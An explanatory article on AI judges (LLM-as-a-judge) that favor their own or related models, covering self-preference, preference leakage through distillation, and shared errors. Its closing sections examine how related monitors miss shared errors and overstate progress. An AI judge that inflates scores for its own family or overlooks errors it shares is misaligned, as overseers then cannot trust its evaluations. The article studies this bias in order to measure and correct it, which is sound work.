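# AI judges that favor their own and related models: comparing model generations fairly

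## AI judges, model families and comparisons over time

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks or chooses between answers written by other models or people. Developers use AI judges to test new models, researchers use them to compare chatbots, and some public benchmarks depend on their judgments. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The generator is the model whose answers the judge evaluates.

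A model can judge its own output. It can also judge the output of an older or newer version of itself, or of another model from the same company, and there is good reason to worry that it will score these related models too high. This concern is greatest when comparing successive models from one developer over several years, because the most convenient judge often comes from the same developer.

### Scoring, choosing and ranking

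Judging takes three common forms, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists as pointwise, pairwise and listwise.

In pointwise judging, the judge scores a single answer to a question. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge has to give its reasoning first and then a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A judge might give a 6 to an answer to "Why is the sky blue?" that mentions scattered sunlight but doesn't explain why blue light scatters more than red.

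In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report a case in which a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it could not see the objects around the user, then gave a list; GPT-3.5-Turbo went straight to the list. Both answers met the request, so the choice between them was a matter of taste. The human rater preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer, while GPT-4, as judge, preferred its own.

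In listwise judging, the judge gets a whole set of answers at once and ranks them. Shown four summaries of one news article, for example, it might return C, A, D, B. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes how an evaluator can also build a ranking indirectly, by sorting the answers' individual scores or by comparing the answers in pairs and counting wins.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of models, which matters in a long series of comparisons. Ten models make 45 pairs per question, and twenty make 190. Judges also often favor whichever answer comes first, so a careful evaluator shows each pair in both orders, which doubles the work. In a test with two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only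 65% of the time. Scoring each answer separately requires fewer judgments but can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected these scores to shift more than pairwise results if the judge model changes.

Part of that shift comes from severity, meaning how harshly a judge scores all answers, whoever wrote them. A severe judge may give a 6 where a lenient one gives an 8. Severity largely cancels out within a single pairwise choice or ranking because it affects every answer equally, but it remains when someone compares this year's scores from one judge with last year's scores from another.

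### Why evaluators use AI judges

A program can grade some answers without a judge, by comparing a sum with the right total or running code against tests. But there is no answer key for a travel blog post about Hawaii, which is one of the prompts in MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues built this set of 80 two-turn questions to test chatbots on writing, roleplay, reasoning and other common uses. They thought it would be extremely hard to write a rule-based program to grade such answers, and they found that older metrics, which measure how similar an answer is to a reference text, were ineffective.

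Having people grade open-ended answers is slow and expensive. For MT-Bench, 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on six models. GPT-4 agreed with these raters on 85% of non-tied votes, while the raters agreed with one another on 81%. Based on these figures, an AI judge seems to be a cheap substitute for a human panel.

GPT-4's agreement with the raters varied around that average, from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models far apart. Successive versions of one model are often close in quality, so the judge tends to be least reliable when comparing them.

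### Families, lineages and two kinds of favor

A model family is one developer's line of models, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models. Models in a family usually share training data, methods and style. A model generation is one version in a series that a developer releases over time. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 are two generations of the same series.

Lineage means descent of one model from another, whether through shared weights (the numerical parameters that training sets), successive versions, or training on another model's outputs. A judge that shares a family or a lineage with the generator is a related judge, and one that shares neither is an outside judge. Company names are only a rough guide to which judges are related, because lineage can cross families. Vicuna-13B, one of the models in the MT-Bench study, started from the weights of Meta's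 LLaMA, and its makers then trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. It therefore descends from Meta's model through its weights and from OpenAI's through its training data.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers more than their quality justifies. Looser definitions leave out quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), for example, defines it as a tendency to favor one's own outputs over those of other models. But a very good model may rank its own answers first because they are better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this problem with studies that only ask a model whether its own text is better than a rival's.

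Family preference is the same extra favor for answers from other models in the judge's family. It needs a separate name because an evaluator can remove self-preference without removing family preference. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), no judge scores its own output, so a judge and a generator can share at most a family. Many ordinary evaluations have the same structure unintentionally, as when the newest model judges only its two predecessors.

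Raw scores make it easy to confuse a judge's favoritism with its severity. Suppose an outside judge gives models X and Y a 7 each, and a second judge, from X's family, gives X a 6 and Y a 5. The second judge is harsher on both models but scores X a point higher than Y. If the outside judge was right that the two are equally good, that one-point gap is family preference.

### Log-probability and perplexity

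Several explanations of the bias, and some ways of measuring it, depend on the probability a judge assigns to a given text. A language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An evaluator can also give the model an existing text and record the probability it assigns to each token in turn.

The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. It is zero when that probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. Logarithms are convenient for long texts because they turn a product of hundreds of small probabilities into a sum.

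Perplexity turns that sum into an average per token and reverses the sign, so that surprising text gets a high number. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of the tokens' log-probabilities )

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, their average is about −1.39, and the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Another model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 would have a perplexity of 16.

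Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Wataoka and colleagues use it to measure how familiar a text is to a judge. It does not measure quality, since a cliché can have very low perplexity and a correct but unusual proof can have high perplexity.

Token probabilities also show how strongly a judge favors an answer. Wataoka and colleagues divided the probability of "A" by the combined probability of "A" and "B", rather than recording only which answer the judge chose. If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, answer A scores 0.75. They then swapped the order of the two answers and averaged the results. These methods require access to token probabilities, which developers do not always grant. The team could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, so they had to leave two of their strongest judges out of that part of the analysis.

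### Whether each generation improves on the last

A developer that releases a new model normally compares it with older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on many measures, from coding to honesty, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. Some of these measures have answer keys, but others, such as how a model handles a long conversation about self-harm, require a person or an AI model to read the replies.

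The MT-Bench paper contains an early example of a model judging itself against its predecessor. GPT-4 gave its own answers an average of 8.99 out of 10 and GPT-3.5's answers 7.94. GPT-4 was very likely the better model, since it also scored 86.4 to GPT-3.5's 70.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. But the MMLU scores support only the direction of the change. The two MT-Bench averages don't show how much of the 1.05-point gap, if any, came from GPT-4 favoring its own answers.

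Even a small bias could matter when the best models are closely matched. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on the Arena leaderboard, which rates models by human votes. Under the usual Elo formula, the 22-point gap between first and fourth place means that the leader should win about 53% of its matches against the fourth-placed model. An AI judge that shifted a few verdicts in every hundred toward its own family could reverse that order.

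### Whether checking keeps up with writing

The other long-run question is whether models can produce work faster, or at a higher level, than anybody can reliably verify it. Such a lag between writing answers and checking them can show up in different ways, and one sign can change without the others.

The volume of AI output makes it harder for people to evaluate. The Decoder reported that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code. Hard tests are also in short supply. Stanford HAI notes that within months, models now saturate evaluations designed to stay challenging for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete and placed Claude Mythos Preview at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Models' reasoning may also be getting harder to read. Anthropic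 described the reasoning text of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of its earlier models.

An AI judge can read about as fast as other models write, but it helps only if its verdicts stay accurate as the answers get harder. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, notes that evaluators would like to use models to supervise systems more capable than the judge, and that a monitor built on the same base model as its subject may share the subject's blind spots. If it does, it will miss the errors they share, and its approval will wrongly suggest that checking has kept pace with the models.

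To measure how far a judge lags behind the models it grades, an evaluator needs a trusted standard and tasks of comparable difficulty over time. The evaluator tracks how often the models' answers meet the standard and how often the judge's verdicts match it, neither of which can be calculated from the judge's scores alone. If the first rate rises while the second stays flat, the lag is growing.

### The handiest judge

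Developers choose related models as judges mostly for practical reasons, as in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). To test whether its models treat opposing political views alike, the company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for help with the same topic from opposite sides. Testing six models produced about 8,100 pairs of replies. Anthropic had done a version of this evaluation by hand, but considered that far too laborious at the new scale. It instead used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it then counted among its most capable models, as the grader. Sonnet 4.5 therefore graded itself, the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 and four rival models.

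The Claude grader offered another convenience besides speed. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, it could work from next-token probabilities, which were not available for OpenAI's GPT-5. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader on a sample of 250 prompts, it had to rely on the written verdicts and could not fully align the two graders' confidence thresholds. Once a developer has such a grader running, it has good reason to keep it for the next release, and an older model then judges its successor.

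Sonnet 4.5 did not obviously favor itself as a judge. It gave itself 94% for even-handedness, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%). GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of individual verdicts, and Opus 4.1 on 94%. Sonnet 4.5's overall scores for the six models had a correlation above 0.99 with Opus 4.1's scores and of 0.86 with GPT-5's, and Anthropic concluded that the results did not depend strongly on the grader. That conclusion seems fair for the broad ranking, but the correlations are weaker evidence about small differences. The scores run from 66% to 97%, so a bonus of a point or two for both Claude models would hardly change the correlations.

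### From the first report to the present finding

Zheng and colleagues first reported the bias in the MT-Bench paper, calling it "self-enhancement bias". GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Because the judges also favored some other models and the data were limited, the team said they could not determine whether the bias existed.

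*InspectorRAGet* (2024) used the same data and was less cautious, reporting that GPT-4 matched the experts closely on all models but seemed to prefer its own responses. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reported results that hint at family preference in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark with GPT-4-Turbo as its default judge. The benchmark ranked GPT models slightly higher than human voters had, and Claude models lower. Work from 2026 mostly finds that current judges favor their own answers, and often their family's, by widely varying amounts. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in every judge they tested on medical questions, whereas Garg found only a slight family effect in the grading of stories.

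## Which relations between models matter, and why judges favor related text

A judge can be related to a generator from a different company. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied one common way this happens. A developer often trains a new model, the student, on answers from a stronger model, the teacher, and the student picks up some of the teacher's habits. If a model related to the teacher later judges the student, it may reward those habits whether or not they make the answers better. Li and colleagues call the resulting inflation of the student's score "preference leakage".

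### Three relations between teacher and judge

The teacher and the judge may be the same model, as when a developer trains a small model on GPT-4o's answers and then uses GPT-4o to grade the small model.

They may also have an inheritance relationship, in which the newer model was made by fine-tuning the older one (training its weights further) or by training on the older one's outputs.

Finally, the two may belong to the same family, such as different versions or sizes of GPT, without either descending directly from the other.

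### How much the judge favors the student

For their students, Li and colleagues used versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B that had not been trained to follow instructions, so that the students would not already have another teacher's habits. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained one copy of each student on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged the copies' answers in pairs on two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. All the Mistral copies started from identical weights, so any difference between them came from the teachers' text.

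The team's preference leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the rates it gets from both teachers. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. If there are no ties, Gemini's student gets 60% from Gemini and 40% from GPT-4o, which is also a 20% excess. The leakage score is the mean of the two excesses, 20%. Because the score is relative, 20% here means that the win rate each judge gives its own student is 10 percentage points above the average.

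Averaged over the two benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. Llama and Gemini also favored their own students, with a score of 16.4% for Mistral students and 21.9% for Qwen students. The scores for GPT-4o and Llama were near zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%. These near-zero scores are hard to interpret because the score measures only how far two judges disagree and includes no human verdict. GPT-4o and Llama may have judged each other's students fairly, or they may have shared preferences that Gemini did not.

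The team then varied the relation between teacher and judge, using only Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

For the inheritance rows, a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini was used to train a fresh Mistral model, which the original teacher (GPT-4o or Gemini) then judged. The judge favored the second Mistral model almost as much as the first, even when the second round of training used different prompts.

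In the family rows, the teachers were still GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but other models judged. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed a moderate bias, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed little. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in architecture and training data, but the judges in the last row were also older and weaker. A judge whose verdicts are partly random pulls every win rate toward 50%, which would lower the bias score even if its underlying preference were just as strong. So the table supports the claim that a student's own teacher is much more biased toward it than the teacher's relatives are, but it is weaker evidence that distant relatives are safe judges.

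### Relations that cross company lines

Training Mistral-7B and Qwen on GPT-4o's answers was enough to make GPT-4o a related judge for both, even though the three models come from different companies (Mistral AI, Alibaba and OpenAI). Two models from rival companies can also become related to each other if both learn from a third company's model.

Li and colleagues trained students on one teacher's answers mixed with human-written text or with answers from many other models. Leakage rose with that teacher's share of the mixture, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. The training method mattered more. The score was 23.6% when the student learned to imitate the teacher's answers, but 5.2% when the teacher only chose the better of two answers and the student learned from those choices. Putting four of the teacher's answers in the prompt as examples, without training, gave −2.7%.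 These results suggest that a judge responds mainly to habits the student learned by imitating the teacher's text.

Public leaderboards show some evidence of the same effect. The three sizes of Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. This is a tiny sample, and the two leaderboards differ in more than their judges. Larger checks are difficult because few developers document which models' outputs they trained on.

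### Recognition

One explanation for the bias is that a judge favors its own writing because it recognizes it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with news summaries. They use "self-recognition" to mean only that a model can pick out its own text, not that it has any notion of itself.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, which also supplied human-written summaries. The researchers then showed each model pairs of summaries, one of which it had written. In one test they asked the model which summary was its own, and in another they asked which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the two stronger models.

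The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles, with the correct author marked, to change how well the models recognized their own text. Both models then exceeded 90% accuracy. Their preference for their own summaries also rose, and across the fine-tuned versions it increased roughly linearly with self-recognition.

To test whether the fine-tuning itself had caused both changes, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and still others to always answer "1" or to answer at random. These copies fell on the same line. Judges also slightly preferred the summaries from before the fine-tuning, which is evidence against the possibility that the fine-tuned models favored their own summaries because they had begun to write better ones.

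This is good evidence that the two tendencies go together in these models, but it doesn't prove that one causes the other, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their pairwise choices generally. Both scores are averages of confidence, so this could have moved them together. The link between recognizing a particular summary and preferring it was also inconsistent. On one news collection, fine-tuning strengthened this correlation in GPT-3.5 from 0.41 to 0.74 but weakened it in Llama 2 from 0.73 to 0.58. And because no human raters scored the summaries, we can't tell from the study how much of each model's preference was justified by the quality of its summaries.

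In a further test, the summaries carried their authors' names, which were sometimes swapped. On one collection, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to whichever summary carried their own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either. A blog post, Tech Trenches' *The Bias Lives in the Weights*, describes a September 2025 experiment that also suggests names matter. GPT-4o and Gemini gave higher ratings to options connected with their own companies, and when the researchers gave a model a competitor's identity, its preference shifted to that competitor. That account is secondhand, and the experiment concerned companies and products rather than a model's own writing.

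The recognition rates are out of date, since all three models date from 2023 or earlier. Later work makes recognition a poor explanation for family preference in particular. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 to identify their students' answers, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing. Yet a small text classifier trained for the purpose picked the right student out of three 82.4% of the time, so the answers contained traces of the teachers that the judges could not report. A judge may still respond to such traces without identifying the author.

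### Familiarity

Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler mechanism, in which a judge prefers text that is predictable to it, and its own text is the most predictable.

They first measured self-preference against human votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. When the human voter preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94%). When the voter preferred the rival's answer, GPT-4 agreed in only 118 of 278 cases (42%). This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges. An impartial judge might show part of the gap too, because human votes are noisy. GPT-4's answers won about seven times as often as they lost, so a judge that correctly rated them better overall would sometimes side with them against an individual voter.

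For six open models used as judges, the team could also calculate the perplexity of each answer, which is low when the text is predictable to the judge. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and, for each group, compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer in a pair. Four of the six judges (Koala, oasst-pythia and two versions of Vicuna) favored the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did.

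The researchers then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not. At the same perplexity, the results for those four judges were similar whether or not the judge had written the answer. Models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 series also favored low perplexity more than the human voters did, even though the dataset contained none of their own answers.

If familiarity is the cause, a judge can favor models in its family without recognizing their text. A predecessor's wording will probably be predictable to a newer model trained on much of the same data, and also to a model from another company that learned from the same teacher model.

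One judge, Oasst-pythia, fits this account poorly. It overrated predictable text, and its own answers were more predictable to it than other models' answers, as was true of every judge, but its self-preference score was slightly negative. The study also does not show that predictability causes the higher ratings, since predictable answers may also share a style or format that the judge favors. The link between predictability and GPT-4's strong bias is an inference, because the researchers could not obtain GPT-4's perplexities. When they read individual cases, they found that GPT-4 and the human voters often differed over style, such as whether an answer should state its premises first, and not over clear factual errors.

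The models that Wataoka and colleagues scored against their own answers are also several generations old. Two later studies are broadly consistent with their findings. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examined how response style and the judge's post-training data (the examples that teach a model how to respond) influence self-preference and can help reduce it. Li and colleagues tested style more directly by having another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the students' answers without changing their meaning. Removing the original style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, each rewrite cut the score less, from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Style and format therefore seem to account for a substantial part of the bias, though more than half of it remained after each rewrite.

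### Shared errors

A judge may also favor a related model because the two make the same mistakes. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* gave the example of a multiple-choice question. To check another model's answer, a judge in effect answers the question itself and compares the results. Two copies of one model will agree more often than two different models, so each will tend to mark the other correct. The same would happen, the commenter noted, if one person sat the test twice.

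Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure this kind of similarity. Simple agreement would be misleading, because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), asks how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

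CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products, then averages the sums over all questions. Chance agreement assumes that the models are independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For questions with k options:

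chance agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. CAPA is 0 when the models agree as often as independent models would, positive when they agree more, and negative when they agree less.

Suppose models A, B and C each answer ten questions with four options, are fully certain of every answer, and get six right. Chance agreement for any two of them is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 3, or about 0.41. Models A and B get the same six questions right and choose the same wrong option on three of the other four. They agree on nine of the ten questions, so their CAPA is (0.9 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.83. Models A and C are both right on only four questions and never choose the same wrong option. They agree on four of the ten questions and their CAPA is about −0.02, so they behave like independent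 models.

If A now judges the other two by accepting any answer that matches its own, it gives B 90% and C 40%, although both deserve 60% and A has no preference for style or authorship. B gains 30 percentage points for mistakes that A shares, and C loses 20 for correct answers to questions that A got wrong.

Goel and colleagues tested whether real judges behave somewhat like A. They gave models 8,707 difficult exam questions twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers, which had a key, to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the key. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice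 version (51% to 41%).

Across 39 models, a judge's scores rose with its similarity to the model it was judging, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation could reflect quality, since more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and remained statistically significant for each. The favor extended beyond family members to any model that made similar mistakes. The researchers caution that they have shown only a correlation. Testing for cause would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which they describe as an open problem.

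They also compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. These were open models available by early 2025, so the finding does not cover later ones. If the trend has continued, stronger judges from other developers may be less independent than they appear. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a later study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that self-preference did not fall as models became more capable, and sometimes rose. That result is consistent with converging errors but does not identify the cause.

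### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results when an evaluator hides the names of the models that wrote the answers, rewrites the answers in a neutral style, or replaces the judge with another model from its family.

| Explanation | Names hidden | Style rewritten | Judge is a cousin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Favor remains if the judge can identify its text from the writing | Favor falls as the text becomes harder to identify | Little favor, unless the judge mistakes the text for its own |
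| Familiarity | No change | Favor falls if the new wording is less predictable to the judge | Favor remains, and is weaker for more distant cousins |
| Shared errors | No change if the answers stay the same | No change if the answers stay the same | Favor remains where the cousin makes the same mistakes |

Hiding names cannot fully remove self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues both found it even though their main tests didn't tell the judge which model wrote each text. Rewriting the text partly reduces self-preference, which is evidence against shared errors as the only explanation, since a wrong answer stays wrong in a new style. This result doesn't help much in deciding between familiarity and recognition, because both depend on the wording.

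The kind of question also matters. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and more on writing and programming. Goel and colleagues, however, found bias on exam questions, where the judge only had to decide whether an answer was right. These results are easier to reconcile if the bias has at least two causes. A judge can reward familiar style on an open-ended request, and it may accept a related model's error on a factual question that it can't answer correctly itself. Removing stylistic differences would not fix the second problem.

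Garg tested a different kind of relation, using language models trained to have different characters, meaning dispositions and values. Research that Garg cites suggests that a model can predict its own behavior better than another model trained on the same data, so a judge might be better at recognizing the character of an author from its own family. In Garg's test, sharing a family did not help a judge recognize the author's character, and judges only slightly favored stories from their own character or family. This is further evidence against recognition as the source of family preference, at least for stories.

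The judge's own character had a clearer effect on the scores it gave to identical stories. Developers now train their models' characters deliberately, so a new judge from the same family may score the same answers differently even if it barely favors related models.

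## How related judges distort a trend across model generations

A judge that favors every generation of a model family by the same amount inflates all their scores equally, so the differences that make up the trend are still correct. The trend is distorted when the judge's bias grows or shrinks from one generation to the next, and several common ways of choosing a judge cause this.

### Three parts of a score

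A simple model shows how this happens. It is an illustration and does not come from a published study. It treats the score a judge gives a generator as a sum of three parts:

score = quality of the generator + leniency of the judge + relatedness bonus

Quality is the score the answers deserve. Leniency is the opposite of severity, so it is negative for a harsh judge. The relatedness bonus represents self-preference and family preference. It depends on both the judge and the generator and is zero for an unbiased outside judge.

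To measure progress, an evaluator subtracts an older generation's score from a newer one's. If the same judge scored both, its leniency is in both scores and cancels:

change in score = change in quality + change in bonus

If a different judge scored each generation, leniency doesn't cancel:

change in score = change in quality + change in leniency + change in bonus

A single series of scores isn't enough to separate real progress from the judge's bonus. Scores of 60, 65 and 71 could come from a fair judge rating three models accurately, or from a biased judge whose bonus grew while the models improved more slowly than the scores rose.

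### One family under different judges

Suppose a developer releases three generations whose true quality is 60, 64 and 68 out of 100, a gain of 4 points each time. Each model can also serve as a judge, and it adds 3 points to its own scores, 1 point to those of an adjacent generation, and nothing to those of a generation two steps away. At first, all the judges are equally lenient, and for simplicity their leniency is zero.

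| Judge | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased outside judge | 60 | 64 | 68 | 4 |
| Newest generation judges all three | 60 | 65 | 71 | 5.5 |
| Oldest generation judges all three | 63 | 65 | 68 | 2.5 |
| Each generation judges itself | 63 | 67 | 71 | 4 |
| Each judges itself, and each new judge is 2 points harsher | 63 | 65 | 67 | 2 |

A judge from the newest generation exaggerates progress because it inflates the scores of the newest models most. GPT-4 was such a judge when it scored itself and GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench. A judge from the oldest generation understates progress because it favors the oldest models most. A developer that keeps an old grader for consistency could therefore underestimate its newer models.

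When each generation judges itself, the bonus is always 3 and the average gain is correct. But this design needs a new judge for each model, and it works only if those judges are equally severe. In the last row of the table, each new judge is 2 points harsher than the one before, and the measured average gain is only half the real one. If each new judge were 2 points more lenient instead, the scores would be 63, 69 and 75, and the average gain would be too high, at 6.

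The outside judge gets the trend right simply because it has no bonus that could change between generations. It doesn't need to be perfectly calibrated. If it took 5 points off every answer, it would give scores of 55, 59 and 63, and the gain would still be 4 points per generation.

A related judge can also distort the shape of a trend. In the example, the gains are 5 and then 6 points with the newest judge, and 2 and then 3 with the oldest. Progress would seem to be speeding up in both cases, although the true gain is the same each time. A judge from the middle generation would give scores of 61, 67 and 69. The average gain is correct, but progress seems to slow sharply after the second model.

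Pairwise judging removes a judge's leniency from each comparison but leaves the difference between the bonuses it gives the two models. If the newest model compares its own answers with its predecessor's, its verdicts reflect a gap of 6 points instead of 4. When the oldest model judges the same pair, its verdicts reflect a gap of 3.

### When the bonus cancels and when it changes

A constant bonus cancels only when the models being compared belong to the same family. Suppose a rival's model has a quality of 66 and receives no bonus from any of the three judges. The second generation, at 64, is 2 points behind it. If the second generation judges both models, it gives itself 67 and the rival 66, so the family seems to overtake the rival one generation early. The same bonus increases the third generation's lead from 2 points to 5. A chart of several families can therefore show the right slope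 for the judge's family but place it too high relative to the others.

A bonus may not stay constant over a long series. Self-preference varies a lot between judges. In *UDA* (2025), it ranged from −38% to +90% on Arena-Hard, where a negative value means that a judge underrated its own answers relative to other judges. It is also unclear whether the bias grows or shrinks as models improve. *Beyond the Surface* found less self-preference in larger models when it compared versions of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, but *UDA* says that larger and more capable models often show more.

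If each generation judges itself and the self-preference bonus falls from 3 to 2 to 1, the scores in the example become 63, 66 and 69, and the average gain appears to be 3 rather than the true 4. If the bonus rises from 1 to 2 to 3, the scores become 61, 66 and 71, and the gain appears to be 5. Self-judging, which measures the gain correctly when the bonus is constant, can therefore understate or overstate it when the bonus changes.

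A judge from another company can become related partway through a series. Li and colleagues found that a judge favors student models trained on its answers, whichever company makes them. Suppose the developer in the example trained only its third generation on the outside judge's answers, and the judge gave that generation a bonus of 3. The three scores would be 60, 64 and 71. The average gain would be 5.5, the same as when the newest family member is the judge, even though the evaluator had changed nothing.

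The upper limit of a scoring scale can shrink a judge's bonus. A judge can add 3 points to an answer worth 90 out of 100, but only 1 point to an answer worth 99. A family that approaches the top of the scale will then seem to improve more slowly than it does, even if the judge's preference for it hasn't weakened. Bonuses probably also vary between tasks, so a change in the mix of questions could change the average bonus even if the models stay the same.

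### Errors that a related judge misses

When a judge marks answers right or wrong, its bias can make it miss errors. This matters for the lag between writing and checking, because reported errors can fall either because the models improved or because the judge catches less.

Suppose an old model and a new one answer the same 1,000 questions. The old model gets 100 wrong and the new model gets 60, a fall of 40%. An outside judge misses 30% of each model's errors. A related judge, which shares some of the models' blind spots, misses 50% of the old model's errors and 60% of the new model's.

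| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| Flagged by the outside judge | 70 | 42 | −40% |
| Flagged by the related judge | 50 | 24 | −52% |

The outside judge misses the same proportion of errors each time, so it finds the true fall of 40%. A related judge that missed 50% both times would find it too. But the related judge's miss rate rises, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. The related judge also misses 36 of the new model's errors, twice as many as the outside judge.

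In this example the lag is growing. The models' accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%, while the share of errors that the related judge catches has fallen from 50% to 40%. Neither change is visible in the judge's own numbers, where errors appear to have halved. The distortion would be worse if both models made 100 errors and the judge's miss rates stayed the same. The judge would flag 50 errors for the old model and 40 for the new one, an apparent improvement of 20% where there was none.

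The related judge's verdicts exaggerate the fall in errors but understate the gain in accuracy. They show accuracy rising from 95.0% to 97.6%, a gain of 2.6 percentage points, when the true gain is 4 points. A reader of a published trend therefore has to know which measure a chart shows before guessing the direction of any distortion.

The example also leaves out correct answers that a judge flags by mistake. If the outside judge wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would flag about 88 answers for the old model and 61 for the new one, and errors would appear to fall by 31%. A person can remove these false alarms fairly easily by checking the flagged answers. Finding the missed errors takes more work, since someone has to check a sample of the answers that the judge approved.

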